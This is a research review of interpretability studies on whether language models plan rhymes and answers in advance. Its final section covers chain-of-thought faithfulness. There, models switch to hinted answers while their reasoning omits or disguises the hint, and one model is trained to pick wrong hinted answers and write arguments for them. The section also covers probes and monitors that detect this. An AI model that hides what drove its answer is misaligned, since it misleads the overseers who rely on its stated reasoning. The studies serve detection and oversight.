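Steered lines are a better test because the first line and its topic belong to a different rhyme. The steering vector could still carry some information about topic, since lines ending in "-ight" words probably mention light and darkness more often than other lines. Averaging over 85 lines with varied endings should remove much of this information, but not necessarily all.

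The researchers also counted the tokens in the second line at which steering changed the most likely next word, and those at which it substantially shifted the whole probability distribution. When they steered Gemma 3 27B from an "-ee" rhyme to "-ight", the most likely word after the opening "Now" changed from "it" to "all", although the whole distribution shifted only slightly. The rhyme can therefore influence a line from its first words. But these counts would also include changes that did nothing to prepare for the rhyme, so the regeneration test is better evidence of backward planning.

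### Articles that change with the answer

The second task was question answering. The researchers paired nouns that take different articles, such as "an elephant" and "a whale", and had Claude Opus 4.1 write questions about them. The full set has 500 questions for 20 nouns. Most are suggestive questions, meant to elicit one particular noun. The rest are neutral questions that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?" Each prompt began with two completed examples, one answered "a bicycle" and the other "an airplane".

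The steering vectors again came from the average activations near the end of questions about each noun. Adding the vector made the new noun more common in the answers. On suggestive questions, though, the models gave it far less often than when a question asked for it. Steering worked better on neutral questions, where the prompt favoured the original answer less.

Steering also changed the article. When Maar and colleagues steered toward a noun that begins with a consonant, the models wrote "a" more often and "an" less often, and steering toward a noun that begins with a vowel had the opposite effect. This happened in all 23 models. The result does not clearly conflict with Hanna and Ameisen's finding that the smallest Qwen-3 models always wrote "a", because the two studies barely overlap at that size. The smallest Qwen-3 model in the project plan on Manifund has eight billion parameters.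 Maar and colleagues had also selected questions that at least two of three small models could answer, and they measured a shift in how often each article appeared, not whether a model reliably chose the correct one.

Steering may sometimes change the article directly rather than through the planned noun. The vector from "eye" to "heart" is the difference between questions answered with "an" and questions answered with "a", so it could contain a signal for the article as well as one for the noun. Hanna and Ameisen had ruled out a similar direct effect in Qwen-3 by freezing the other features, but mean-difference steering cannot separate the two signals.

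Maar and colleagues came closer to separating them in a small experiment on Gemma 3 27B, using counting problems like Hanna and Ameisen's. In one, 4 of 7 keys were lost, and the model had to continue the answer from "Now there". It normally wrote "are 3". Steering at the question mark made it write "is" in 93% of attempts and "1" in 58%. When the researchers added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1". So the steering must have affected the number directly, not only by changing the verb.

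This example was unusually successful. Across the ten test questions whose answer was 3, steering produced "is" only 9.4% of the time and "1" only 9.0%. If the question about keys was among them, it accounts for nearly all of the effect on the verb. Steering in the opposite direction, from 1 to 3, produced "are" in 52.8% of cases but never "3", as one would expect if the model chose the verb separately from the number.

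### Two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B

The researchers then looked for the parts of a model that carry the rhyme into the second line. They steered the instruction-trained version of Gemma 2 9B at the line break and examined points in the second line where its predictions changed sharply. Two attention heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31, accounted for much of the change.

To measure the contribution of these two heads, the researchers ran the model without steering but replaced the heads' outputs with those from a steered run. They then subtracted the model's score for the first token of the original ending from its score for the first token of the steered ending. In the couplet about the brick house, for example, the original token is "every" and the steered token is "sun". A positive difference means the model favours the steered ending.

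| Original ending | Difference without steering | Steered ending | Difference with full steering | Difference with the two heads replaced | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| every trick | −2.6 | sun and rain | 5.48 | 4.61 | 89% |
| in vain | −3.37 | quite sick | 4.77 | 1.47 | 59% |
| where true joy will sing | −14.5 | bathed in golden light | 3.39 | 2.06 | 93% |
| day and the night | −4.94 | the ages they sing | 0.93 | −1.07 | 66% |

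The last column is how far the two heads moved the difference, as a share of how far full steering moved it. For the brick house, this is

$$\frac{4.61-(-2.6)}{5.48-(-2.6)} \approx 0.89$$

In the last couplet the heads recovered 66% of the effect, but the difference stayed negative, so the model still favoured the original ending.

None of the tokens compared is a rhyme word. The heads affect the choice of "sun" over "every" two words before "rain", which is direct evidence that the rhyme influences earlier words. Later layers convert what the heads copy into specific words. Replacing the MLP outputs in layers 30 to 39 recovered almost the whole effect of steering.

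The two heads attend to the last word of the first line and the line break after it, and their attention changes little throughout the second line. But they significantly affect the next word only at certain positions, usually toward the end of the line. This resembles what Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3, where attention brings in the rhyme near the end of the second line. The two studies agree more on the mechanism than on whether to call it backward planning.

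These results come from four couplets in one model, at points the researchers selected because steering made a large difference there. They don't show whether other models also rely on so few heads. The same two heads contributed little to question answering, where a head in layer 39 seemed to matter most.

### Why the two studies disagree

Hanna and Ameisen also removed the last word of a line and had the model replace it, but they asked a different question about the result.

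| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 23 versions from four families, 1B to 32B | Qwen-3 models, 0.6B to 14B |
| Intervention | 1.5 times the average difference between two rhymes, at one token | Old rhyme features multiplied by −3 and new ones by 7, at the end of the first line |
| First line when the model refills the gap | Deleted | Present, and steered toward the new rhyme |
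| Comparison | Intended rhyme against chance | Steered line against original line |
| Result | Above chance in every model | Steered line no clear help in reaching the new rhyme |

Suppose that *R* is the new rhyme, *m* is the steered second line without its last word, and $m_0$ is the original second line without its last word. If *f* stands for the first line with steering toward *R*, the studies tested the following inequalities:

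$$\text{Maar and colleagues:}\quad P(R \mid m) > \text{chance}$$

$$\text{Hanna and Ameisen:}\quad P(R \mid f, m) > P(R \mid f, m_0)$$

A line can pass the regeneration test if its words make the rhyme even slightly more likely than usual. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the steered first line already pushes the model toward the new rhyme, so the words of the second line have to add to that push. A weak preparation for the rhyme could easily be visible in the regeneration test but too small to notice in Hanna and Ameisen's.

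This is especially likely if the rhyme influences only the last few words. The steered line about the brick house reads "And stood for years, enduring sun and rain". With the first line and "rain" deleted, "sun and" is enough to make "rain" a likely ending, so the line would probably pass the regeneration test. But the original wording, "enduring every", could also lead to the new rhyme, for instance with "strain". If steering supplies the "-ain" sound, the model may end on that sound about equally often after either wording, and the line would fail Hanna and Ameisen's test.

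In the four couplets from Gemma 2 9B, steering changed only two to five words of the line, and sometimes only the last word. Without steering, the model once continued the brick couplet with "And stood for years, a testament to stick". Steered toward a different rhyme, it once wrote "And stood for years, a testament to yore". The words before the ending are identical, so they were not chosen to set up either rhyme. Other lines change early, as when "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

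Even a short lead-in counts as backward planning by either group's definition if the model chose it because of the coming word. Hanna and Ameisen found a few such cases in Qwen-3, including "in the night", and described their couplet test results as moving in the right direction in the 8B and 14B models. They concluded that *strong* backward planning is absent, which is compatible with a weak effect in the same models.

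Hanna and Ameisen's choice of Qwen-3 may also have made the effect harder to find. In Maar and colleagues' tests, the instruction-trained Gemma 3 1B rhymed slightly better than the instruction-trained Qwen-3 8B, which is eight times larger. Maar and colleagues also found that models that rhyme better tend to score higher on their measures of planning, so a family that rhymes poorly may also plan its rhymes poorly. Hanna and Ameisen did not test Gemma 3 27B, which did well on those measures.

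The word "universal" holds only in a limited sense. In every model that Maar and colleagues tested, a coming rhyme had some influence on the words before it, but the models come from only four families, and the test is easy to pass. The result also does not show that the models share a single mechanism for planning. Even within Gemma 2 9B, the rhyme and question-answering tasks used different attention heads, which fits Hanna and Ameisen's view that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with common tasks.

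An extended regeneration test could measure how early in the line the preparation begins. Deleting the last four or five words instead of one would remove short lead-ins such as "sun and". If the intended rhyme still returned more often than chance, the preparation would have begun before those lead-ins.

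## April to September 2026: where in the text the plan is held

Lindsey and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Haiku's planned rhyme at the line break between the two lines of a couplet. Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme in all 23 of their models, but in most of them only by intervening at the last word of the first line, just before the line break. During 2026, researchers compared the two positions in open models. The positions are only a token or two apart, but the difference matters because an intervention at the last word can steer the rhyme even in a model that hasn't planned one.

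### Changing the cue instead of the plan

Suppose a model has read "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and has to write the next line. If someone changes "fright" to "fear" in the text, any model that can rhyme will try to rhyme with "fear", whether it plans the ending in advance or improvises, using the earlier word only when it needs a rhyme.

Changing the activations at "fright" can have the same effect as editing the text. In the early layers, the activations at a word mostly represent the word itself, and Maar and colleagues' steering at the last word typically worked best in those layers. Their intervention may therefore have changed only the model's representation of the sound it had to match. A model can represent that sound without having chosen a word that rhymes with it.

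This doesn't invalidate the regeneration test, which showed that the words before the ending suited the new rhyme. But a model could produce such words by using the stored sound as it writes.

A line break has no sound of its own, so any information about the rhyme there must have arrived through attention. The model doesn't need that information at the line break to rhyme if it can look back at the last word. An effect at the line break is therefore better evidence that the model has prepared something for the next line. It isn't conclusive, because attention may only have copied the sound of "fright" there.

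### Probes and patches in 14 models

In *Where's the Plan?*, published in May 2026, Nicole Ma and Nick Rui of Stanford University tested both positions in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The largest was Llama 3.1 70B.

The researchers first trained linear probes to predict the word that would end the second line. The models completed 1,200 couplets, 1,000 for training the probes and 200 for testing them. On average, the final word came about eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary prose, probes that looked eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, probes at the first line's last word and at the line break did far better.

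Probes at the line break also did better than probes at the words of the second line. Those words can attend to the end of the first line too, so if information about the rhyme simply spread to every later position, the probes should have worked about equally well there. The gap in accuracy between the line break and the first word after it grew from 11 percentage points in Gemma 3 1B to 38 in Gemma 3 27B. In the other two model families, the gap was clear in the largest models but indistinguishable from zero in those with eight billion parameters or fewer.

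On this evidence, the largest model in each family might have a plan at the line break. Ma and Rui then used activation patching to test whether the models relied on the information. They wrote five pairs of prompts, and the prompts in each pair differed only in the last word of the first line. The two words had similar meanings, such as "fright" and "fear" or "grief" and "pain", so the rhyme changed while the topic stayed nearly the same. Each prompt also included the first few words of the second line.

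The researchers copied activations from one prompt of a pair into the other and sampled 20 continuations per pair. In one success, the "fright" poem continued "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear". The table shows how often some of the models switched to the new rhyme when activations were copied at every layer.

| Model | Last word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
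| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models, only Gemma 3 27B switched rhymes more than 7% of the time when the researchers patched the line break. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B had information about the rhyme at that position but apparently didn't use it. They seem to get the rhyme from the last word of the first line instead, as in Hanna and Ameisen's attribution graphs, where smaller Qwen3 models draw on the end of that line shortly before the rhyming word.

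Ma and Rui suggest that the unused information may be there only because the line break attends strongly to the word before it.

### How the rhyme reaches the line break in Gemma 3 27B

Patching one layer at a time showed when the line break becomes important. In the early layers of Gemma 3 27B, changing the activations at the last word often switched the rhyme, but changing those at the line break did not. Around layer 30 of 62, the effect at the last word dropped sharply and the effect at the line break rose. Ma and Rui call this change a handoff. The effect at the line break peaked at layer 33, where patching switched the rhyme in 63% of lines (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%).

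They leave open whether the model normally reads the rhyme from the line break, or responds to it there only when someone has inserted a different one. The drop at the last word suggests that the model normally does read the rhyme from the line break. After about layer 30, changing the last word makes little difference, so by then the model must be getting the rhyme from somewhere else.

The researchers next looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme across. They ranked heads by how much attention the line break pays to the last word, and tested the highest-ranked ones in two stages:

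1. Run the original poem with the activations at its last word replaced by those from the other poem, and record what each head delivers to the line break.
2. Run the original poem again without that replacement, but substitute the recorded outputs of the chosen heads at the line break.

In the second run, the other rhyme could enter only through those heads. Five heads in layers 28 and 30 were enough to switch the rhyme in 57% of lines, compared with 63% when the whole activation was replaced. Random sets of heads had no effect. In a simpler version of the test, substituting only the top one, two or three heads had almost no effect.

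The 90% figure is imprecise. It compares two rates from the same five pairs of prompts, and its confidence interval extends past 100%. Whole-activation patching at layer 33 succeeded 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the pair. Five was also the best-performing number of heads, and sets of five to nine heads switched 44% to 57% of lines.

The evidence that the line break plays a special role in Gemma 3 27B is stronger. When Ma and Rui used steering vectors instead, with ten rhyme families and many more prompts, steering at the line break produced the intended rhyme in 85% to 95% of lines across layers 30 to 40. Maar and colleagues had also found a pronounced effect at the line break in this model and in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test, so Gemma 3 27B is not the only open model that uses this position.

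Both models use the last word of the first line as well as the line break. In Gemma 2 9B, the two attention heads that bring the rhyme into the second line read from both positions. In Gemma 3 27B, Maar and colleagues blocked attention to one position, the other, or both. The model rhymed poorly only when they blocked both, though its lines led up to the rhyme best when they blocked neither. Gemma 3 27B seems to keep the rhyme in both places and can use either one if necessary.

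### A copied sound or a chosen word

Ma and Rui's patching results would look much the same if the five heads only copied a sound, because the heads take their information from the last word and the researchers counted any word with the new rhyme as a success. Replacing MLP outputs at the line break had no effect on the rhyme. If the model turned the sound into candidate words there, as Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to, its MLPs would probably be involved.

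A sparse-autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 9B also suggests that the plan specifies a sound. The feature responds to words that rhyme with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets with that rhyme, Maar and colleagues found that it was also active on the line break after the first line. The model therefore represents the rhyme at the line break partly in the same way as it represents the sound of a word it has just read.

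But the feature was not active on the line break after the *second* line, although that line also ended in a word with the same sound. The model seems to carry the sound forward only when the next line has to rhyme, rather than copying the previous word at every line break. In Llama 3.1 8B, a similar feature responded to the rhyming words but not to the line breaks, as one would expect from a model that cannot be steered at the line break.

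To tell whether a model has chosen a word or only copied a sound, researchers can change the word and keep the sound the same. Maar and colleagues did this at the line break, where they tried to steer models between "light" and "night". They partly succeeded, more so in Gemma 3 27B than in Gemma 2 9B, and a change of rhyme sound cannot explain that success.

A vector calculated from lines that suggest "night" may also represent a topic such as darkness. The test is still some evidence that the line break in Gemma 3 27B can influence the choice of word as well as the rhyme. The evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku is stronger, because features for "green" at the line break made the model end the line with a word that didn't rhyme.

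### A replication at a different position

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, April 2026) reported that the original position test had replicated in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Jacopin uses "prolepsis" to mean an early commitment that later layers do not correct.

The prompts were four-line poems with the last word missing. In one, the third line ended in "about" and the fourth began "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin used an open cross-layer transcoder to suppress features for the "-out" rhyme and inject a feature for "around" at each position in turn. The probability that Gemma would write "around" next stayed near 0.00000005 at every position but one, where it jumped to 0.457.

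Like the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, this graph had a single spike. But the spike was at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the missing word, instead of at the line break. An intervention there can make the model write "around" without affecting any plan.

Jacopin corrected the paper in July. The revised version no longer calls the last token a planning site, and it reports that interventions at the line break have no effect in these models. Jacopin also withdrew the observation that rhyme features were active at the last token. The software had read the transcoder's input from the wrong point in each layer, and the features' activity was zero once that error was fixed.

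The April paper found that six methods without transcoders, including steering vectors and activation patching, failed to redirect the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B, and concluded that these methods could not detect planning. Yet Maar and colleagues steered the rhyme in the same model with a simple average difference. The choice of position may also explain this discrepancy, since they steered at the end of the line that set the rhyme, whereas Jacopin injected his steering vectors at the last token of the prompt. The revised paper limits the conclusion to the six methods it tested.

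### Three claims in the original result

In September 2026, Jacopin published a larger stress test, *Planning or Improvisation?*, of four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. It divides the result for Claude 3.5 Haiku into three claims:

- An intervention works at only one position.
- That position is the line break before the line.
- The line break holds a representation of the planned word before the model writes the line.

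Only the first claim held up. Jacopin tested seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, and in each the intervention worked at only one position. This was the last token of the prompt in six combinations and the token before it in the seventh. In a further analysis of 444 pairings of a poem with a new rhyme, the effect was large enough to detect in 247, and in those it was always greatest at the last token.

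When Jacopin injected randomly chosen features, they also usually had their greatest effect at the last token, so this pattern is not specific to rhyme. The rhyme features differed in the size of their effect. In two of the seven combinations, they raised the injected word's probability to 48% and 85%, while no random feature raised the probability of its own favoured word above 0.3%. In the other five combinations, they never raised it to 1%.

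To test the third claim, Jacopin examined every transcoder feature active at the line breaks and at several other positions, and counted those that pointed to the coming rhyme. In Gemma, none of the features at the line breaks pointed to it, compared with 0.28% of those in the middle of a line. In Llama the shares were 1.02% and 2.06%, and in the Qwen3 models they were about equal. Such features were therefore not concentrated at the line breaks in any of these models, although the models may still store a planned word there.

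### When the model has a whole line to write

Most of these prompts stopped one word short of the rhyme, so there was little left to plan. Jacopin therefore cut the poems off at the line break before the last line, intervened there, and let the models write the whole line. The experiment produced 8,640 lines.

In Gemma 2 2B, injecting "around" at the line break made it the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 cases but left the rhyme unchanged, as in "Around the town, she went about." In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a word injected at the same position usually appeared at the end of the line.

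Jacopin counted the new rhyme in 4 lines with the injection and 20 without it, after excluding lines in which the injected word appeared before the final word. Before this exclusion, the injection seemed to produce the new rhyme slightly more often, in 38 lines compared with 21, but some of those lines began with "around" and repeated it at the end.

The choice of features may explain the different outcomes in Gemma and Claude. Lindsey and colleagues found their features by tracing back from a completed rhyme. Jacopin had no graphs for tracing back through his transcoders, and instead searched for features that promote particular words in the output. Such features tend to make the model write the word immediately. If Gemma represented planned words in some other way, these experiments could have missed them.

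Activation patching avoids this problem because it needs no features. Jacopin wrote pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. He copied the activations at every layer from the line break after that word in one poem into the other, and had Gemma 2 2B write the fourth line.

The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines with patching and 4 of 1,260 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemma produced the original rhyme in only 28% of lines without patching, so even a perfect transfer might not have yielded the new rhyme much more often than that. But the experiment could have detected a rate as low as 1.4%. Patching also didn't affect the original rhyme, which appeared in 384 lines with patching and 357 without.

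The copied activations did carry some information about the other poem, since the fourth line opened with that poem's rhyme word in 33 cases, compared with 4 without patching. As in the larger Qwen3 and Llama models, the activations at the line break contained some information about the preceding word, but the model did not use it for the rhyme.

This result covers only Gemma, because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely on these poems to be worth testing. Patching also left the last word of the third line in place, so Gemma could still use it. The experiment therefore rules out a plan at the line break that controls the rhyme, but not one elsewhere.

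### Size, missed plans and improvisation

Jacopin considers three explanations for the difference from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models may be too small, the transcoders may miss the plans, or the models may improvise.

Where the plan is held probably depends on model size. In the Gemma 3 family, patching the line break switched the rhyme in at most 1% of lines at 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters, but in 67% at 27 billion. Jacopin estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times larger than the models in his stress test, although Anthropic has not published its size.

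But size cannot fully explain the effect. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B are both larger than Gemma 3 27B and did not show it, while the much smaller Gemma 2 9B responded to steering at the line break. In an April paper, Jacopin suggested that the number of layers might matter more than the number of parameters. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, rhyme words appeared in the middle layers and faded before the output, whereas in the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B they persisted. But Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and showed no such effect, so depth alone isn't enough either. Both open models with a clear effect at the line break are Gemma models, which suggests that something in their design or training contributes, though Ma and Rui do not know what.

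Missed features are a less likely explanation now that two patching experiments have produced the same result without a transcoder. Patching at the line break showed no effect in Gemma 2 2B, or in 13 of the 14 models that Ma and Rui tested. For the original result to hold in these models, the plan would have to be somewhere other than the line break, or spread over several positions so that changing one made little difference.

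Improvisation is the simplest explanation for the smallest models' behavior. An earlier version of Jacopin's paper stated it as a finding, but after reviewers objected, he concluded only that the stress test had not recovered a plan. Failing to find a plan is weaker evidence of improvisation than finding a different mechanism would be.

Pure improvisation also fits poorly with the regeneration test, which all of Maar and colleagues' models passed, including Gemma 2 2B. An account between planning and improvisation fits better. In this account, the model retains the sound at the end of the first line, which influences some of the words that follow, but it selects a particular rhyme only when it reaches the rhyming position. For most of the open models, the experiments provide no evidence of more planning than that.

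### A newer production model

No one has repeated this test of position on a production model newer than Claude 3.5 Haiku. The nearest equivalent is a May 2026 experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the model at the line break of the carrot couplet, which often changed the couplet's ending from "rabbit" to "mouse" or "house".

Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", so a stronger or weaker memory of that sound would not explain the result. The edit also replaced "carrots" with "cheese", which might well lead the model to write about a mouse but would not explain why "house" became just as common. The simplest reading is that Claude Opus 4.6 can hold a particular ending at the line break.

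The experiment does not show that the line break is the only such position, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not report steering at any other position, including the last word. OpenAI and Google do not appear to have published a similar experiment on their production models.

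## 2023 to 2026: answers taken from hints, and reasoning that does not say so

Researchers can study many more hinted answers, such as the one that led Claude 3.5 Haiku to invent a cosine value, than planned rhymes, because they only have to edit the prompt. Since 2023, they have added hints to thousands of exam questions and counted how often models adopt the hinted answer and how often their reasoning mentions using the hint. More recently, they have trained probes to predict, before a model writes any reasoning, whether it will follow a hint.

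### The same question with and without a hint

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced the design of asking models the same questions with and without a biasing cue, such as a suggested answer. The cues changed the answers of models such as GPT-3.5, but the models' written reasoning did not mention the cues.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, applied the same test to reasoning models, which have extra training to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Asked which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview correctly answered Mississippian. When told that a Stanford professor thought the answer was Hohokam, it switched to that answer. One response favoured Mississippian at first and then deferred to the professor. Another falsely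 stated that the Hohokam were associated with the temple-mound builders and did not mention the professor, so a reader could not tell where the claim came from.

Only switches to the hinted answer count. A second model then judges whether the reasoning credits the hint, which gives

$$\text{acknowledgment rate} = \frac{\text{switches that the reasoning attributes to the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

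Models change their answers 1% to 5% of the time for reasons other than the hint, such as randomness, so Chua and Evans chose hints with a larger effect, typically 10% to 30%.

When DeepSeek R1 switched its answer after the professor's hint, it acknowledged the hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek V3, which has the same base model but no reasoning training. The rate was 47% for QwQ and 68% for a Gemini reasoning model. When the user asked "Are you sure?", almost no model cited that question as the reason it changed its answer.

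In one response, Gemini wrote, "Let's work backward from the professor's answer", so a model can reason backward from a hint and say that it is doing so. The acknowledgment rate measures how often models acknowledge the hint, not how they use it.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1

In April 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 with six types of hint. These included a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and a message saying that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. Some hinted answers were correct and others were deliberately wrong. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) summarises the researchers' paper.

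When a hint had changed the answer, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the class of hints that included unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

Chen and colleagues then trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult maths and coding problems, expecting a model that relied more on its reasoning to report it more fully. The model acknowledged its use of hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, and 20% on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions.

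In another experiment, training rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The model learned to do this in more than 99% of cases, but in most test scenarios its reasoning mentioned using the hints less than 2% of the time. It often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to writing toward a fixed endpoint, although training had taught the model to adopt the endpoint.

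Anthropic points out that the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without a chain of thought. On harder tasks, a model may have to show what it relies on.

### Newer models, and judges that disagree

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open reasoning models. The hints pointed only to wrong answers and changed the model's answer in 10,276 of about 36,000 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was almost unrelated to model size.

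R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments. Judging alone can make a large difference, as two methods applied to the same responses show:

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel of three models |
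|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader's expected answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorized access to the answers | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword method accepts any mention of the professor's opinion, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Many chains with the professor's hint evidently mention the opinion without giving it as the reason for the answer.

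A model that usually acknowledges the hints it follows can still have many answers changed by unacknowledged hints if it follows hints often. Qwen3.5-27B and MiniMax-M2.5 had similar acknowledgment rates, 68.3% and 73.1%, but Qwen followed hints in 44.6% of runs and MiniMax in 20.2%. Unacknowledged hints therefore changed about 14% of Qwen's answers and 5% of MiniMax's.

Readers who see only the final reply can miss that the model followed a hint. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) checked the reasoning and the reply separately in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. The reply did not acknowledge the hint in more than half of the cases, and in 11.8% the reasoning did not acknowledge it either.

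Models that work as agents may meet hints in emails or files instead of the user's message. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models, with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, information about a user's views and then asked about a contested issue. When an answer matched the user's views, they checked the reasoning for a stated decision to tailor it. Such statements were less frequent in all 15 models when the same text arrived through a tool, and also when the models had to infer the views from raw messages. Each issue had only two sides, so some answers probably matched by chance, but this is unlikely to explain a gap that appeared in every model.

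### Omitting a hint and disguising it

Reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse omission with falsehood. They asked models the same question up to 128 times and counted how often at least one of *k* responses mentioned the hint. With a professor's hint and *k* = 16, Gemma 3 4B mentioned it at least once in close to 90% of cases. They take this as evidence that the model often uses the hint without having room to mention it.

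The figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of responses would reach it too. Its chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 responses would be $1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$. The judge was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones.

Their second test bears more directly on whether the answer comes first. Let *x* be the question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, and *c* and $c_h$ the chains of thought the model writes for each. If *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, the hint's effect has a direct part and a part that passes through the reasoning:

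$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

To measure the indirect effect, the researchers removed the hint from the prompt but kept the reasoning it had produced. With the professor's hint, that reasoning made the hinted answer more likely in all three of the smaller models they tested, even when it never mentioned the hint. The direct and indirect effects were often similar in size. For metadata hints, which simply state the answer, the direct effect was usually larger.

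The indirect effect means that the reasoning contributes to the answer, but it doesn't rule out that the model chose the answer first and wrote the reasoning to justify it. Such reasoning should also make the chosen answer more likely, just as Claude's invented cosine value led to the user's answer.

### Motivated, resistant and aligned answers

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for such reasoning in the activations of three open models: Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. They took questions from four benchmarks, MMLU, AQuA (algebra), ARC-Challenge (science) and CommonsenseQA. Three types of hint suggested an answer:

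- a statement that an expert indicates the answer
- an earlier reply, written by the researchers but attributed to the model, that gives the answer
- a tag in the question's metadata that marks the answer as correct

They asked each question once without a hint and once with a hint for every option. In one example from ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B chose A without a hint. Its possible responses to hints fall into three main categories:

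| Hinted option | Answer with the hint | Category |
|---|---|---|
| B | B | Motivated: the model switches to the hinted option |
| B | A | Resistant: the model keeps its own answer |
| A | A | Aligned: the hint agrees with the answer it gave anyway |

When the metadata marked B as correct, Qwen switched to B and justified it without mentioning the metadata, so this response was an example of motivated reasoning. The models rarely switched to an option other than the hinted one.

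These labels come entirely from comparing answers. "Motivated" means the answer changed to match the hint, which does not establish that the model chose the hinted answer before it reasoned. The supposed earlier reply produced the most motivated answers, and metadata produced the fewest. Models resisted hints most often on algebra problems and less often on commonsense questions.

### Probes before and after the reasoning

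Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes on activations from two points, just before the first token of the reasoning and just after the last. They used nonlinear probes, which generally did better than linear ones, and tested the probes on questions not used in training. For the expert and metadata hints, they also excluded reasoning that contained the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata".

For comparison, they gave GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, the hinted prompt, the full reasoning and the answer. They asked it to judge whether the model that wrote the answer would have answered differently without the hint. This comparison used only motivated and aligned responses, because the answer alone shows when a response is resistant.

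The probes run before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading all of it. The probes run afterwards did better than GPT-5-nano, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama. In the ARC-Challenge example, GPT-5-nano missed the hint's influence, while the probe gave the response a score of 0.954 for motivated reasoning.

Before any reasoning, the probes were also tested on separating motivated responses from all others, including resistant ones. Their area under the ROC curve (AUC) ranged from 65% to 82%. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random motivated case above a random case of another kind, so guessing would score 50%. *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models*, an earlier workshop abstract, describes similar predictions from early in the reasoning of Qwen2.5-7B.

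The comparison favours the probes because they trained on thousands of labelled responses from the same model, benchmark and type of hint, whereas GPT-5-nano had only instructions. A larger monitor, or one given examples, might do better. The results do show that, before the model writes anything, its activations contain information about whether the hint will change its answer.

### Why the hint fades and returns

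Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify which option the hint had named. In Qwen3-8B, with MMLU questions and an expert's hint, a probe at layer 20 was right 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell almost to chance (25%) in the middle and rose to 95% at the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hinted option as it approaches its answer.

The 99% figure is weak evidence of planning, because attention can copy the hint from the prompt to the position where the reasoning begins, whether or not the model will follow the hint. The probes could also identify the hint at the end of the reasoning, even when the model's answer did not match it, so they cannot just be detecting the answer the model has chosen.

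The low point in the middle is hard to reconcile with a model that keeps the hinted answer active and steers every sentence toward it. The model could still steer toward the answer by looking up the hint whenever required. Hanna and Ameisen found something similar in Qwen3's couplets, where attention retrieves the rhyme from the first line shortly before the model uses it.

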